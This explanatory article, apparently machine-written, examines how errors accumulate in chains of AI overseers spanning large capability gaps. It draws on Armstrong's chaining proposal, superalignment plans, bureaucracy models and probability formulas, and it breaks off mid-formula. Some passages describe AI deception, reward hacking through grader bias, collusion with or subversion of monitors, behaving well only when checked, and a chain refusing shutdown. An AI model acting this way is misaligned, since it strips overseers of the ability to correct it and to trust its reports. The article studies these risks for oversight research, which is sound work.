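# Error accumulation in chains of intermediate agents across large capability gaps

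## Capability gaps and chains of intermediate agents

An overseer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system checks the system's output and corrects it if necessary. This works as long as the overseer is roughly as capable as the system. If the system is far more capable, the overseer may be unable to tell good output from bad. A capability gap is a difference in ability between two agents. It matters for oversight when it is so large that the weaker agent cannot reliably check the stronger one.

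One proposed remedy is to place intermediate agents between the weakest and the strongest, each only slightly more capable than the one before. The sequence is a chain if each agent interacts only with its immediate neighbours, and a link is the interaction between two neighbours. The baseline for every comparison is direct oversight, in which the weakest agent judges or instructs the strongest without intermediaries. In most proposals, the weakest agent is a human and the rest are AI models.

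### Why a large gap defeats the overseer

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of how it means to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, uses the example of an AI system that writes long legal contracts. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that a contract of several thousand pages does what the client asked for. A client who tried anyway could not follow the reasoning, because the system might have chosen a definition on page 40 to suit a clause on page 2,100. She could not check the result, because whether one clause is harmless depends on hundreds of others. She also could not foresee the consequences, which depend on how courts and rivals will read the text years later. Human onlookers face the same difficulty on a smaller scale when they try to judge how good a move by the Go program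 AlphaGo is.

Extra effort in checking an AI's answers does not always help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed people long answers from a version of GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, and structured guidance from the model on how to check its claims gave no overall advantage. In a companion study with 192 participants, the model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Arguments for both possible answers helped people where the model was wrong but brought no overall gain. Neither study tested expert overseers or current systems, as the model dates from 2023. The team also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment, whose participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Recchia and colleagues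 describe the result as a potential "dependency trap": people want AI most where human judgement is unreliable, but they need human judgement to be confident in the AI.

### Many small risks against one large one

Shah and colleagues expect oversight to get harder as the capability gap between overseer and system widens. They also think an overseer has enough advantages to manage a system moderately more capable than itself, even if the same methods would fail with a superintelligence, an AI far beyond any human. In a chain, each agent would oversee one only moderately more capable than itself.

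A chain of intermediate agents has more places where something can go wrong. Suppose that each of ten links has a 1% chance of passing on an error. The chance that at least one of them does so is at most 10%. The chain is therefore better than direct oversight that would fail in 30% of cases, but it has no advantage over direct oversight that would fail in only 1%. Dividing a gap into ten equal pieces is certain to help only if each piece carries less than a tenth of the original risk, and risk is not guaranteed to shrink that fast.

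Chains of supervisors also face an objection in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no procedure can determine exactly whether a fully general AI is aligned, meaning that it acts as the people it serves intend. Any supervisor able to audit such a system must itself be fully general, so the same problem applies to it. However many layers of supervisors there are, the top one remains uncertified. The argument concerns only exact guarantees, though, and the paper grants that layered supervision has some practical value. The theorem does not estimate the failure rate, which is what people willing to accept a small one need to know.

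### Standing chains and successions

In a standing chain, all the agents stay in place and relay messages. A human asks the first agent a question, which passes it to a slightly stronger agent, and so on up the chain. The answer returns by the same route. Stuart Armstrong's early proposal for a chain of AIs works this way. Every message crosses every link, so each message brings new chances of error, but a human who notices a bad answer can ask again or replace the agent at fault.

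In a succession, each agent trains or approves its replacement. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a version called nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one that then counts as trusted. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the usual rationale, which is that if weaker, trusted systems develop stronger ones step by step, no system ever faces work drastically different from the work on which developers tested it. Each handover happens only once. A mistake made there can persist in every later generation, and the agent best placed to notice it may no longer be in use.

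*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses this problem in considering what guarantees a government could give about its AI systems. A promise about one system is worth little if that system can help build a successor without the same limits. The paper suggests that system *n* should refuse to help create system *n*+1 unless *n*+1 will also carry the guarantee. Developers already find it hard to steer one system reliably, and the paper presumes that making this steering persist over many generations would be harder. A guarantee that did persist would also be hard for people to amend, even if the principle behind it was badly chosen.

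Most successions work through training, which adjusts a model's very large number of internal values until its outputs come closer to some target. A label is the target for one example, such as the right answer to a question or a grade for an answer. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the grades people would give and use it to grade the main model's output. Distillation trains a fast model to imitate a slower or larger system, using that system's outputs as labels. In weak-to-strong training, the labels come from a model less capable than the one being trained. A label usually records a judgement without the reasons for it, so the next generation has to guess those reasons.

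### What goes up and what comes down

Weaker agents in a chain pass wishes, labels and standards up to stronger ones, which pass explanations, forecasts and verdicts back down. The client sends up her wish to be able to leave the contract after five years without penalty, and a warning comes down that clause 212 would let the other side charge her for leaving.

Communication fails differently going up the chain than going down it. On the way up, each receiver is more capable than the sender. It may understand more than the sender put into words, or it may settle on a reading that the sender never intended and would not recognise. On the way down, each agent has to restate the matter for a less capable listener, and the conclusion alone is easiest to restate. A conclusion such as "The contract is safe" can pass through any number of agents unchanged, but nobody further down can check it.

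### Five kinds of error

Random noise is error without a pattern. For example, a lawyer might grade the same clause as acceptable on Monday and risky on Friday. Hard problems produce more noise. Anthropic's 2025 list of open problems, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, mentions questions where experts agree that a correct answer exists but disagree about what it is. Noise is the mildest of the five because it averages out over many independent labels.

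Omission is the loss of true information that should have accompanied a message. A model's reasons may lie in statistical regularities across a large body of data, as Shah and colleagues point out, or in concepts that ordinary language can't describe briefly. The contract system might prefer one wording because of a pattern across thousands of past disputes. If it passes down the recommendation without that reason, no agent two links further down knows there was a reason to ask about.

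Agents share a bias when they tend to make the same mistakes on the same inputs, so their errors are correlated. Reward models, for instance, tend to favour longer answers. Shah and colleagues suggest that this may be because informative answers happen to be long, or because tired human raters use length as a sign of quality. If the rater, the reward model and the next model all favour length, none of them catches this error in the others, and adding more agents with the same preference provides no protection against it.

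A capable learner can also exploit a bias in its grades. Anthropic compares such a learner to a student who is tested by a less intelligent teacher and learns to write answers that earn high marks, even when the student knows they are flawed. If *R* is the grade the model receives and *R*\* is the grade a faultless judge would give, a model that can predict *R* − *R*\* can raise its score by seeking out answers for which this difference is large. A wider capability gap probably makes the difference easier to predict.

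Drift is a gradual change made of steps each too small to notice. The client wants to leave "without penalty". The first agent passes this on as "without significant penalty", the second as "at reasonable cost", the third as "on customary terms". Each agent compares its wording only with the version it received and finds it close enough. Shah and colleagues use "goal drift" differently, to mean a change in one system's aims as it reasons and learns during use. They leave it to future work because the models of April 2025 did not seem to them to reason powerfully enough for it.

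Deliberate deception by a stronger agent is the gravest kind of error. The system detects that a clause harms the client but defends it well enough to withstand all her questions. In lectures that Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method of training models on human feedback, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. This is one researcher's reading of recent evidence, but deception would make measured failure rates unreliable in a way that milder errors do not. Anthropic warns that an AI monitor's failures may cluster in the episodes where the other model behaves maliciously, because that model subverts the monitor or colludes with it. The per-link failure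 rate is the probability that a link passes on something wrong or approves something it should reject. Measuring this rate on honest agents is therefore a poor guide to how often a link with a dishonest agent will fail.

### Who proposes chained oversight

Google DeepMind's paper is the clearest current statement from a laboratory, though Shah and colleagues call it a research agenda and defer the risks peculiar to superintelligence. If anyone does build superintelligence, they expect a key part of safety to be "bootstrapping": AI systems that are already aligned design their successors, and align them better than humans would. (Experimenters use the word more narrowly, for weak-to-strong training in stages through models of intermediate size.)

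The paper sets out two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned model; if that fails, monitoring and access controls should stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm. Only the first supports a chain of intermediate agents, because a misaligned model under such controls could still sabotage the research on its successor, and novel research is hard to verify. Even without sabotage, it might not try its best. Each generation therefore has to be aligned, which is a stronger requirement than being harmless. Shah and colleagues also assume that capabilities grow without large sudden jumps. Chains depend heavily on this assumption, since a jump would leave no intermediate agents to fill the gap.

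Engels and colleagues group the DeepMind paper's "hierarchical supervision" with Anthropic's proposals and with iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems out of answers to easier ones. In the DeepMind paper itself, the phrase means only that a cheap monitor screens a model's output and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable and expensive monitor. This saves money on checking but does not by itself extend trust from a weaker agent to a stronger one.

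The closer match in Anthropic's list is "recursive oversight". Developers start from an imperfect signal *R*, such as the approval of human raters, and build an improved signal *R*′, perhaps with help from AI assistants trained on *R*. Ideally, they can then repeat the process to reach *R*″ and beyond, but nothing in the procedure ensures that *R*′ is closer to the truth than *R*. Anthropic presents the list as directions in which it would like to see progress, not as its own programme, though it does some work in these areas.

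In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast computing power to "iteratively align superintelligence". In an interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the plan was to train the automated researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. Humans would thus oversee only the first link in the chain. OpenAI set a goal of four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

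The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI folded the work into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike said the company had invested too little computing power in the problem, and *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited sources who said the team never received the promised share. No automated researcher of the planned kind existed by then, so the team's closure is not evidence for or against chains of intermediate agents.

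Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to repair ten known faults in other models, including deception and sycophancy. The best automated methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one under repair. Chen and colleagues chose faults whose repair they could measure with public benchmarks, partly because an automated researcher's errors could go undetected on tasks that people judge badly. Each repair took only about 30 minutes of training on a single processor, which suggests that a strong model was repairing much weaker ones. In a chain of intermediate agents, weaker models would have to align stronger ones.

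In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring sufficiently (both quoted in Singh, *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*). Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' plans might work. But in a June 2026 interview, he saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working through the transition from human-level AI to something beyond it, which a chain of models would have to cover (Reed, 2026).

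## Hierarchies of minds as a model for the chain

Stuart Armstrong, who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described supervising a superintelligence through intermediaries in a 2007 manuscript. In March 2008 he asked a mailing list for comments, in a message headed *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008). He imagined a hierarchy of minds with people at the bottom. Nobody could study such a hierarchy then, but economists had long studied hierarchies of people, in which orders and reports also pass through intermediaries and often arrive changed.

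### Armstrong's chain

Armstrong assumed that AI systems can improve themselves, and that they will go far beyond anything people can imagine while keeping a basic grasp of humans and human language. He thought a simple instruction, such as a single wish, would not make the most capable of these systems safe, and neither would "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In his view, people would have to guide the AI's moral development themselves. He conceded that this "seems ridiculous" when the guides are so limited, and offered the chain as a way to do it.

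In the AGI chaining proposal, people begin with an AI simple enough for them to understand. Once they trust it, it builds and checks a somewhat better AI, which builds and checks a third, until the chain reaches an intelligence that no human could assess. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *AGI Chaining* says each improvement has to be small enough for the creator to understand what it has made. An earlier wording in the edit history of LessWrong's *AGI Chaining* adds that each AI improves only a copy of itself, while the original stays at its own level so that it can keep talking to its makers. The earlier agents therefore remain in place after the chain is built, and the agent that approved each handover is still available to notice a mistake in it.

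In the abstract for a seminar in Oxford, Armstrong said that his approach reduces the "hard problem of friendliness" to the "somewhat easier problem of trust". "Friendliness" was then the usual word for an AI being good for humanity. To solve that problem directly, people would have to specify the right values for a mind they cannot follow. With a chain, each agent has to decide only whether its neighbour is trustworthy. This is simpler, but it works only if trust carries over from one link to the next. Suppose a person has good reason to trust the first AI, and the first AI trusts the second. The person then has reason to trust the second only if the first is not just honest but also a good judge of minds slightly more capable than its own.

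The finished chain gives each end the work it does well. Armstrong thinks people are very bad at predicting the consequences of certain decisions but skilled at judging whether those consequences are sound. The top AI therefore works out what would follow from a particular moral system, and humans decide whether they could accept the result. Suppose the question is whether to abolish inheritance, so that everyone's wealth goes into a common fund when they die. People cannot foresee what that would do to families, savings and politics over a century. The top AI forecasts the effects, the AIs below it restate the forecast in simpler terms, and the people at the bottom say whether they would want to live in such a society. If they would not, the AIs pass their objection up the chain and the top AI tries another rule.

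Armstrong called the procedure "both political and imperfect". The outcome depends on which decisions people make and how they make them. He was aiming for a very good future in which nobody is killed, not the best possible one. He also claimed that the procedure is robust. If AI turns out to have a ceiling, for example, the chain ends there and people can still use it.

### What to do when a link fails

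The AI Alignment Forum's entry lists Armstrong's rules for handling failures. If any AI in the chain claims to be untrustworthy, or another agent claims that it is, the chain gathers diagnostic information and people start again from scratch. They also start again if the chain passes its integrity checks but then acts in an untrustworthy way. Any agent can therefore force a restart. This suits a designer who would rather lose years of work than miss a fault, but one false alarm can end a sound chain.

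If people restart until no link reports a fault, the chain they end up with is also more likely than a typical chain to have a fault that no link can detect. Suppose that of every 100 chains people might build, 90 have a fault that some link reports, five are sound and five have a fault that no link can detect. Only 5% of all chains have a hidden fault, but half of those that pass do. People should therefore be more suspicious of a chain that passes after a long run of failed attempts.

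If the chain refuses to let people shut it down and can stop them from doing so, people can only negotiate and hope. That offers little protection, so the other rules depend on people being able to shut the chain down. By the time the chain can refuse, several links have probably failed, since the agents below it should have caught such an AI before it became that strong.

Another rule covers chains that fail repeatedly and chains in which an AI reports that supervision is slowing it down too much for further progress. By then, people will at least have done some safe research, and they can either accept the limit or accept an AI they do not trust. However, the AI's report comes from the agent being supervised, and people may have no way to check it.

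Armstrong has no remedy for a chain that breaks without anyone noticing. In that case, according to the wiki entry, "we're probably doomed". The proposal therefore depends on the chance of an unnoticed break, which none of his rules reduces.

A later, similar proposal tries to do so. Carlson suggests that each AI could test its more capable successor with an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover. If a prover with a false claim has at most an even chance of surviving each round of questions, its chance of surviving 100 independent rounds is at most 2^−100, which is effectively zero. The method is attractive for a chain because the verifier does not need to match the prover's ability, but it requires a claim in mathematical form. Carlson would translate the rules that govern an AI's behaviour into prime numbers and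 use number theory to check that the behaviour is "safe". Such a proof can establish that an AI follows the rules as its designers wrote them, but not that the rules express what people meant by safe.

Armstrong concedes that even a chain that works is slow. Supervision at every level delays development, each restart takes people back to an AI simple enough for them to understand, and each new AI can be only a little better than its creator. In the earlier LessWrong version, the top AI also has to wait for consent from the bottom before it acts. Armstrong also doubts that a chain would come close to the best possible future, because it learns only from the values people hold now.

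### Orders and reports in a bureaucracy

Authority in a government department is at the top, so orders go down and reports come up, whereas in Armstrong's chain it belongs to the least capable agent, at the bottom. In both, members act on secondhand accounts of what others said.

In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, compared passing messages through a hierarchy to the children's game "whispering down the lane". Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson, in an essay for Econlib, quote his claim that error increases "exponentially" with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. If Tullock is right about complexity, a long chain will garble the reasons for a verdict well before the verdict, because the reasons are more complex.

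Coyne's *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction* also reports Tullock's estimate that senior officials would need hundreds of times the talent of junior ones to process everything their subordinates know. Real officials have nothing like that advantage, so they decide on partial information. The human in Armstrong's chain is in a worse position, because every agent that reports to her, directly or indirectly, is more capable than she is.

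Motives add to the distortion. An article on Mises Wire describes a president who receives a two-page memo on foreign affairs, distilled level by level from the work of hundreds of thousands of intelligence agents. Tullock objected to the hopeful view that the president now knows more about the subject than anyone, because each official along the way gets ahead by pleasing a superior, and the most pleasing summary is not always the most accurate. Developers who train AI models on human approval reward pleasing reports in much the same way, although the models do not seek promotion.

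Tullock wanted to shorten the chain by letting people close to the work make more of the decisions. In a chain of AIs, this would mean letting the stronger agents act on their own judgement, but the chain exists because people can't assess that judgement. His other suggestion, unannounced checks on random samples of a subordinate's work, applies better to AIs, because the ninth AI can grade the tenth's work even though the human can't. The checks depend on surprise, though, since an agent that can tell a check from ordinary work needs to behave well only during checks.

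Coyne applies Tullock's ideas to Iraq, where L. Paul Bremer ran the civil administration for the United States from May 2003 to June 2004. Bremer dismissed thousands of members of the former ruling Baath Party from government and military posts. The country lost people who knew how to run it, and the insurgency grew stronger. Coyne attributes this partly to the size of Bremer's organisation, in which local knowledge was scattered among many subordinates. This is one interpretation of a single case, and Bremer might have made the same decision with better reports. Some officers, including Major General David Petraeus, could see the order's effects firsthand, and they defied it by setting up employment programmes for the people Bremer had dismissed. An AI halfway along a chain might also disobey for good reasons, but the people at the bottom could not easily distinguish it from one that disobeyed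 for bad reasons.

Haeffele and Hobson quote a more general warning from Tullock that a task may require more coordination than any hierarchy large enough to perform it can achieve. The equivalent for AI would be a capability gap so wide that any chain long enough to cross it is too long to carry the message.

### Williamson's model of control loss

Two years after Tullock's book, Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, put the problem into a formula. Oliver Williamson, who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, defined control as the fraction *α* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. An organisation with *n* levels has *n* − 1 links. If *α* is the same at every link, and nothing later in the chain restores what an earlier link has lost, the fraction that reaches the lowest level is

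*A* = *α*^(*n* − 1)

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, illustrate this with two unequal links. If 90% of a chief's instructions reach a middle manager intact, and 95% of those reach the worker intact, the worker receives 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of what the chief intended. Over ten links that each preserve 90%, only about 35% would remain.

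Williamson wanted to explain why firms do not grow for ever. If each manager supervises *s* people, adding a level multiplies the workforce, and roughly the wage bill, by *s*. Useful output grows only by a factor of *αs*, because some of the new work does not serve the firm's aims. Eventually another level costs more than it brings in, though this happens later if *α* is closer to 1. A firm can stop growing then, and people building a chain of AIs can also stop, as Armstrong's rules allow, but they have to do without the more capable AI they wanted.

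The number of levels also depends on how many people each manager supervises. A hundred workers need three levels, including their own and the chief's, if each manager supervises ten people, and four if each supervises five. Managers with five subordinates have more time for each of them, so *α* should rise, but the message must cross a third link. If the links in the three-level firm preserve 90% each, the four-level firm does better only if its links preserve more than about 93%. Designers of AI chains must likewise choose between a few wide gaps and many narrow ones, and the formula does not predict how much *α* improves as the gap narrows.

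Williamson treated *α* as constant, but Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn let it vary over time in a simulation of a boss and a perfectly honest, obedient worker. The boss decides what to ask based on what she already knows. Random noise slightly garbles every question and answer, so her picture of the situation becomes slightly wrong. Her next questions then miss more of what matters, and the answers help her less. In eight of ten runs, each covering 100 decision periods, control suddenly collapsed at an unpredictable moment and never recovered. Control also deteriorated in the other two runs when they were extended. By the end, the boss knows too little to work out what has gone wrong. Armstrong's unnoticed break might look much like this to the people at the bottom.

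The collapse depends on one modelling choice, though. In an earlier version, answer quality fell in proportion to question quality, and control varied without collapsing. It collapsed only when the researchers raised one of the quality terms to the power of 1.2, so that poor information did disproportionate harm. They justify the exponent with experiments on how people distort what they remember, and acknowledge that the model proves nothing. Still, the model includes a risk that Williamson's formula leaves out. An overseer with a mistaken picture asks the wrong questions, and even honest answers may not correct her.

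### Why organisations do better than the formula

Large organisations with many levels do function. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2004) tested Williamson's wider theory, which also includes the advantages of size and of splitting a firm into divisions. These advantages tend to offset the losses from poor communication, so a firm can be profitable while its chief loses some control. The success of such firms therefore offers little reassurance to people who build a chain in order to keep control.

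Later links in a chain can sometimes repair the damage done by earlier ones, using knowledge that was not in the message. If an office of ten people receives an order for 10,000 desks, a sensible clerk will infer the manager's intention and ask whether somebody meant ten. The economists Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring can keep errors in check, so that firms could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy can never be more faithful than its original, but their objection overlooks what the reader may already know.

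Managers and staff can often do this because they have similar minds. A manager who once did her subordinate's job knows what he probably meant and what he might be tempted to hide. A person dealing with an AI has much less to go on. Two AI models from the same developer may resemble each other more closely than either resembles a human. If so, the link between the human and the weakest AI could be the hardest to get right, even if they differ little in ability.

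Managers also get information from outside the hierarchy. A director hears from customers, reads the newspapers and employs auditors, so favorable reports from subordinates cannot hide a collapse in sales for long. A human in a chain has some of this protection when people can soon check the chain's claims, as when engineers load-test a bridge that an AI designed, but almost none when the claims concern what abolishing inheritance would do over a century.

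Organisations also let people skip levels. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn mention lateral channels that carry information between the shop floor and the chief executive. These matter because a question takes more effort when it has to go through the formal structure, as another Econlib essay on bureaucracy points out, and non-experts cannot simply ask the experts what they meant. The human in a chain could question the top AI directly, but she would then be relying on direct oversight, which the chain was supposed to replace. Skipping a single level might be more useful, because she may understand the second AI well enough to compare its account with what the first AI told her.

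AI chains have some advantages over human ones. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn trace distortion to four steps: formulating a message, sending it, receiving it and remembering it. Computers can send and store text exactly, and every agent can attach the human's original words to its own version, although a far more capable reader may still misunderstand them.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* adds that developers might be able to build AI staff that share an institution's values, whereas human staff often want something different from the person who delegates to them. Staff who shared their superior's aims would have no reason to flatter, which would solve much of Tullock's problem. But this assumes that developers can already align AI systems reliably, and Forethought observes that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling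 one another.

### Tiers of emulated minds

Links would be easier to manage if every pair of neighbours in the chain had similar minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a hierarchy of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its members are emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to think and act as the originals would. An emulation would start out with human motives. The danger is that making it more intelligent might also change what it wants. Bostrom proposes arranging the emulations in tiers, with the less enhanced supervising the more enhanced.

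A supervisor in such a hierarchy would know a great deal about the mind it supervised, since the two might differ by only a few modifications. Engineers could also enhance one copy of a person, leave another copy alone and compare the two. If only the enhanced copy became ruthless, the engineers would have good reason to blame the enhancement and could withdraw it. AI developers can make the same kind of comparison by keeping a copy of a model from before each round of training.

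The human starting point does not carry over to AI models, because nobody has yet emulated a human brain and AI models acquire their dispositions through training. Even a chain of emulations would have a weakness, since copies of one person share that person's blind spots.

Small enhancements may not be small in every respect, either. Evolution has had time to prepare human minds to cope fairly well with ageing, minor injuries and strong emotions, but not with precise alterations by engineers. An enhancement that adds very little intelligence could still seriously damage someone's conscience. Similarly, in any chain whose designers measure its steps by ability alone, two neighbours can be close in capability but want very different things.

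### The king and his ministers

Armstrong later criticised a related proposal, Paul Christiano's iterated amplification. In this scheme, a person works with many copies of an AI, developers train a faster AI to imitate the whole team, and a person then works with copies of the new AI. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (Armstrong, 2018) compares a late stage of this process, when the AIs have become far more capable than the person, to a king with all-seeing ministers. The king makes every decision, but he cannot master the facts himself, so he relies on his ministers to summarise them and to predict what each policy would do. The ministers can lead him to any decision through their choice of words.

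If the ministers agree to lie, the king has no defence. Armstrong is even more concerned about ministers who tell the truth. Suppose the king is considering whether to abolish inheritance. His ministers might report that within two generations no child would begin life with an unearned fortune. Or they might report that most families would have to sell the house they grew up in. Both statements could be true, and the king might approve the policy after hearing one and reject it after hearing the other. The ministers could mislead him this way without conspiring if they all shared a bias, such as a habit of putting the good news first. The king cannot get an independent opinion, because the ministers who would check the policy for harmful side effects are the ones he already suspects.

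Ordering the ministers to summarise neutrally may not help, because Armstrong doubts that neutral summaries exist. Human preferences are incomplete and contradictory, and they shift with how a choice is presented. A king who cares about both fairness and family may never have decided which matters more to him, and a summary that emphasises one of them can settle the question without his noticing. Armstrong thinks every way of summarising or predicting might change what the king wants. In that case, the ministers would in effect choose the policies that the king approves.

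This objection also applies to Armstrong's own proposal from ten years earlier. The chain relied on people's skill at judging whether consequences are acceptable. The king may have that skill in full, but he sees only his ministers' descriptions of the consequences.

The king has many ministers and can play them off against each other, whereas the human at the bottom of a chain hears only from the AI next to her. But that AI is only slightly more capable than she is, so she has a fair chance of noticing when it tries to lead her with clever wording. She has much less protection against omissions higher up. If the top AI leaves the lost family homes out of its forecast, the AI just below may be capable enough to notice. But if that AI shares the top AI's bias, it will pass the forecast on in good faith, and the agents further down are less and less able to fill in what is missing.

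Readers of Armstrong's essay defended amplification in the comments. One pointed out that Christiano wants the AIs to be corrigible, meaning that they try to help the person and keep the person in control, and does not rely on their having exactly the right values. A corrigible minister would presumably tell the king about the family homes without being asked. The commenter thought that corrigibility might survive small errors in training better than values would, because an AI with slightly wrong values has a motive to manipulate people into accepting them, but allowed that this hope "may well be a mirage".

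Another reader, who had been working with Ought, an organisation studying amplification, replied that the method breaks large problems into tasks that humans can understand. People could then inspect the pieces and find where something went wrong, although this becomes harder once developers train a single model to imitate the whole team. Armstrong's chain has no such pieces, because the forecast at the top comes from a single mind that no human can follow.

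## How errors combine from link to link

Williamson's formula assumes that no later link restores what an earlier one has lost. A model of errors in a chain of AIs can start from the same assumption and then relax it. Let *n* be the number of links and *e* the per-link failure rate.

### Failures that no later link repairs

Suppose that a single failure spoils the message for good. If the links fail independently, meaning that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the message survives each link with probability 1 − *e* and all of them with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chain's failure rate is therefore

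*P* = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With ten links, a per-link rate of 1% gives 9.6%, and a rate of 5% gives 40.1%.

Links may not fail independently. Even so, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, *ne*, which is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second. A chain reaches this limit only if no two links ever fail on the same message. If all ten links fail on exactly the same messages, the chain fails only as often as a single link, at rate *e*. So if a developer knows only that each of ten links fails 5% of the time, the chain's failure rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

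Correlated errors lower the failure rate when every link has to get the message right, because the failures fall on the same few messages. They are dangerous when several agents check the same piece of work and one alert inspector is enough, because the inspectors tend to miss the same faults. Ten independent inspectors who each miss 5% of faults would all miss a given fault about once in ten trillion cases, whereas ten identical inspectors would all miss it 5% of the time.

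Links also differ in quality, and the worst one can cause most of the chain's failures. Suppose nine links each fail 1% of the time and the tenth, perhaps the one between the human and the weakest AI, fails 30%. The chain then fails in about 36% of cases. Halving the failure rate of every good link lowers this only to 33%, but halving the bad link's rate lowers it to 22%.

### Errors that cancel

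A yes/no message, such as a verdict on whether the contract is safe, can recover by accident, because a later link may flip a wrong answer back to the right one. Let *q*ₖ be the probability that the verdict is wrong after *k* links. It is wrong after the next link if it arrived wrong and the link passed it on faithfully, or if it arrived right and the link flipped it:

*q*ₖ₊₁ = *q*ₖ(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*ₖ)*e*

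Rearranging gives 1 − 2*q*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − 2*e*)(1 − 2*q*ₖ). The quantity 1 − 2*q* starts at 1, because the verdict is right when it sets out, and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e* at each link. After *n* links,

*q*ₙ = (1 − (1 − 2*e*)^*n*) / 2

*Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016), a survey of how tiny devices could signal by releasing molecules, gives the same formula for a message that crosses a row of noisy channels. With ten links and a 5% error rate at each, the final verdict is wrong 32.6% of the time. This is lower than the 40.1% chance that at least one link makes an error, because an even number of errors flips the verdict back to the correct one.

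Even with cancellation, a yes/no verdict is wrong 49.7% of the time after 50 links, which is barely better than a coin toss. Cancellation also depends on there being few possible messages. If the message is one of a hundred equally likely wordings, a second error will rarely restore the original, and the failure rate over ten links is about 40.0%, almost the same as without cancellation.

Errors must also go in both directions. Suppose that each agent sometimes changes "unsafe" to "safe" but never the reverse, as agents that want to please might. A warning that a contract is unsafe is then lost over ten such links 40.1% of the time, because no later agent turns the false reassurance back into a warning.

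### Drift as distance

Many messages are more or less close to what the sender meant, rather than simply right or wrong. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) therefore sets a tolerance, *η*, and counts a model's output as acceptable if it is at most *η* from a reference answer. The same approach can apply to the client's wish to leave the contract without penalty. Suppose each agent shifts the meaning of her wish by one unit and she would accept a total shift of five.

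If the shifts are unbiased, meaning each is as likely to favour the client as the other side, they partly cancel. The variances of independent shifts add, so the variance after *n* links is *n* and the typical distance from the original is √*n*. After ten links the meaning has typically moved 3.2 units, and after 25 links it has moved five. If every shift favours the other side, the distance is *n*, and the meaning reaches the five-unit tolerance after only five links.

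Real links probably combine a small bias with larger random shifts. Suppose the bias is 0.1 units per link and the random part is one unit. Over ten links, the bias contributes one unit and the random shifts about 3.2, so a test of a short chain would show mostly noise. The two contributions are equal at 100 links, and beyond that the bias dominates. A tester would have to average the shifts in about 400 messages to detect this bias at a single link with reasonable confidence.

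Because neighbouring agents compare only adjacent versions of the message, ten changes of 0.9 units in the same direction can each stay within a one-unit limit and still move the message nine units in total. Comparing each version with the client's original words could catch the change at the second link, where it reaches 1.8 units.

### Damped and magnified errors

In all these cases, an inherited error passes through later links at its original size unless a new error happens to offset it. But a later agent may also shrink the error, or make it worse. Suppose that each link multiplies the error it inherits by a factor *r* and then adds one unit of its own:

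*d*ₖ₊₁ = *r* *d*ₖ + 1

If each link multiplies the error it receives by *r* and then adds 1 unit of its own, a chain that starts with no error has a total error of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*n* − 1) after *n* links. If *r* = 1, the total is *n*, so ten links give an error of 10. If *r* = 0.8, ten links give about 4.5, and an endless chain never exceeds 5, because at 5 each link would remove as much error as it adds. If *r* = 1.2, ten links give about 26, and a hundred give more than 400 million. In a long chain, whether *r* is above or below 1 therefore matters far more than how much error each link adds.

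The clerk who queries an order for 10,000 desks damps an error. The boss in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's simulation magnifies one, since a mistaken picture leads her to ask worse questions. Language models can magnify errors in a similar way when they reason in steps, because an early mistake stays in the text that the model reads before it writes the next step. An appendix to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple rule: the failure rate at each step equals a clean rate, *q*, plus a constant *c* times the sum of the failure rates at all earlier steps. If *q* is the same throughout, the failure rate at step *t* is

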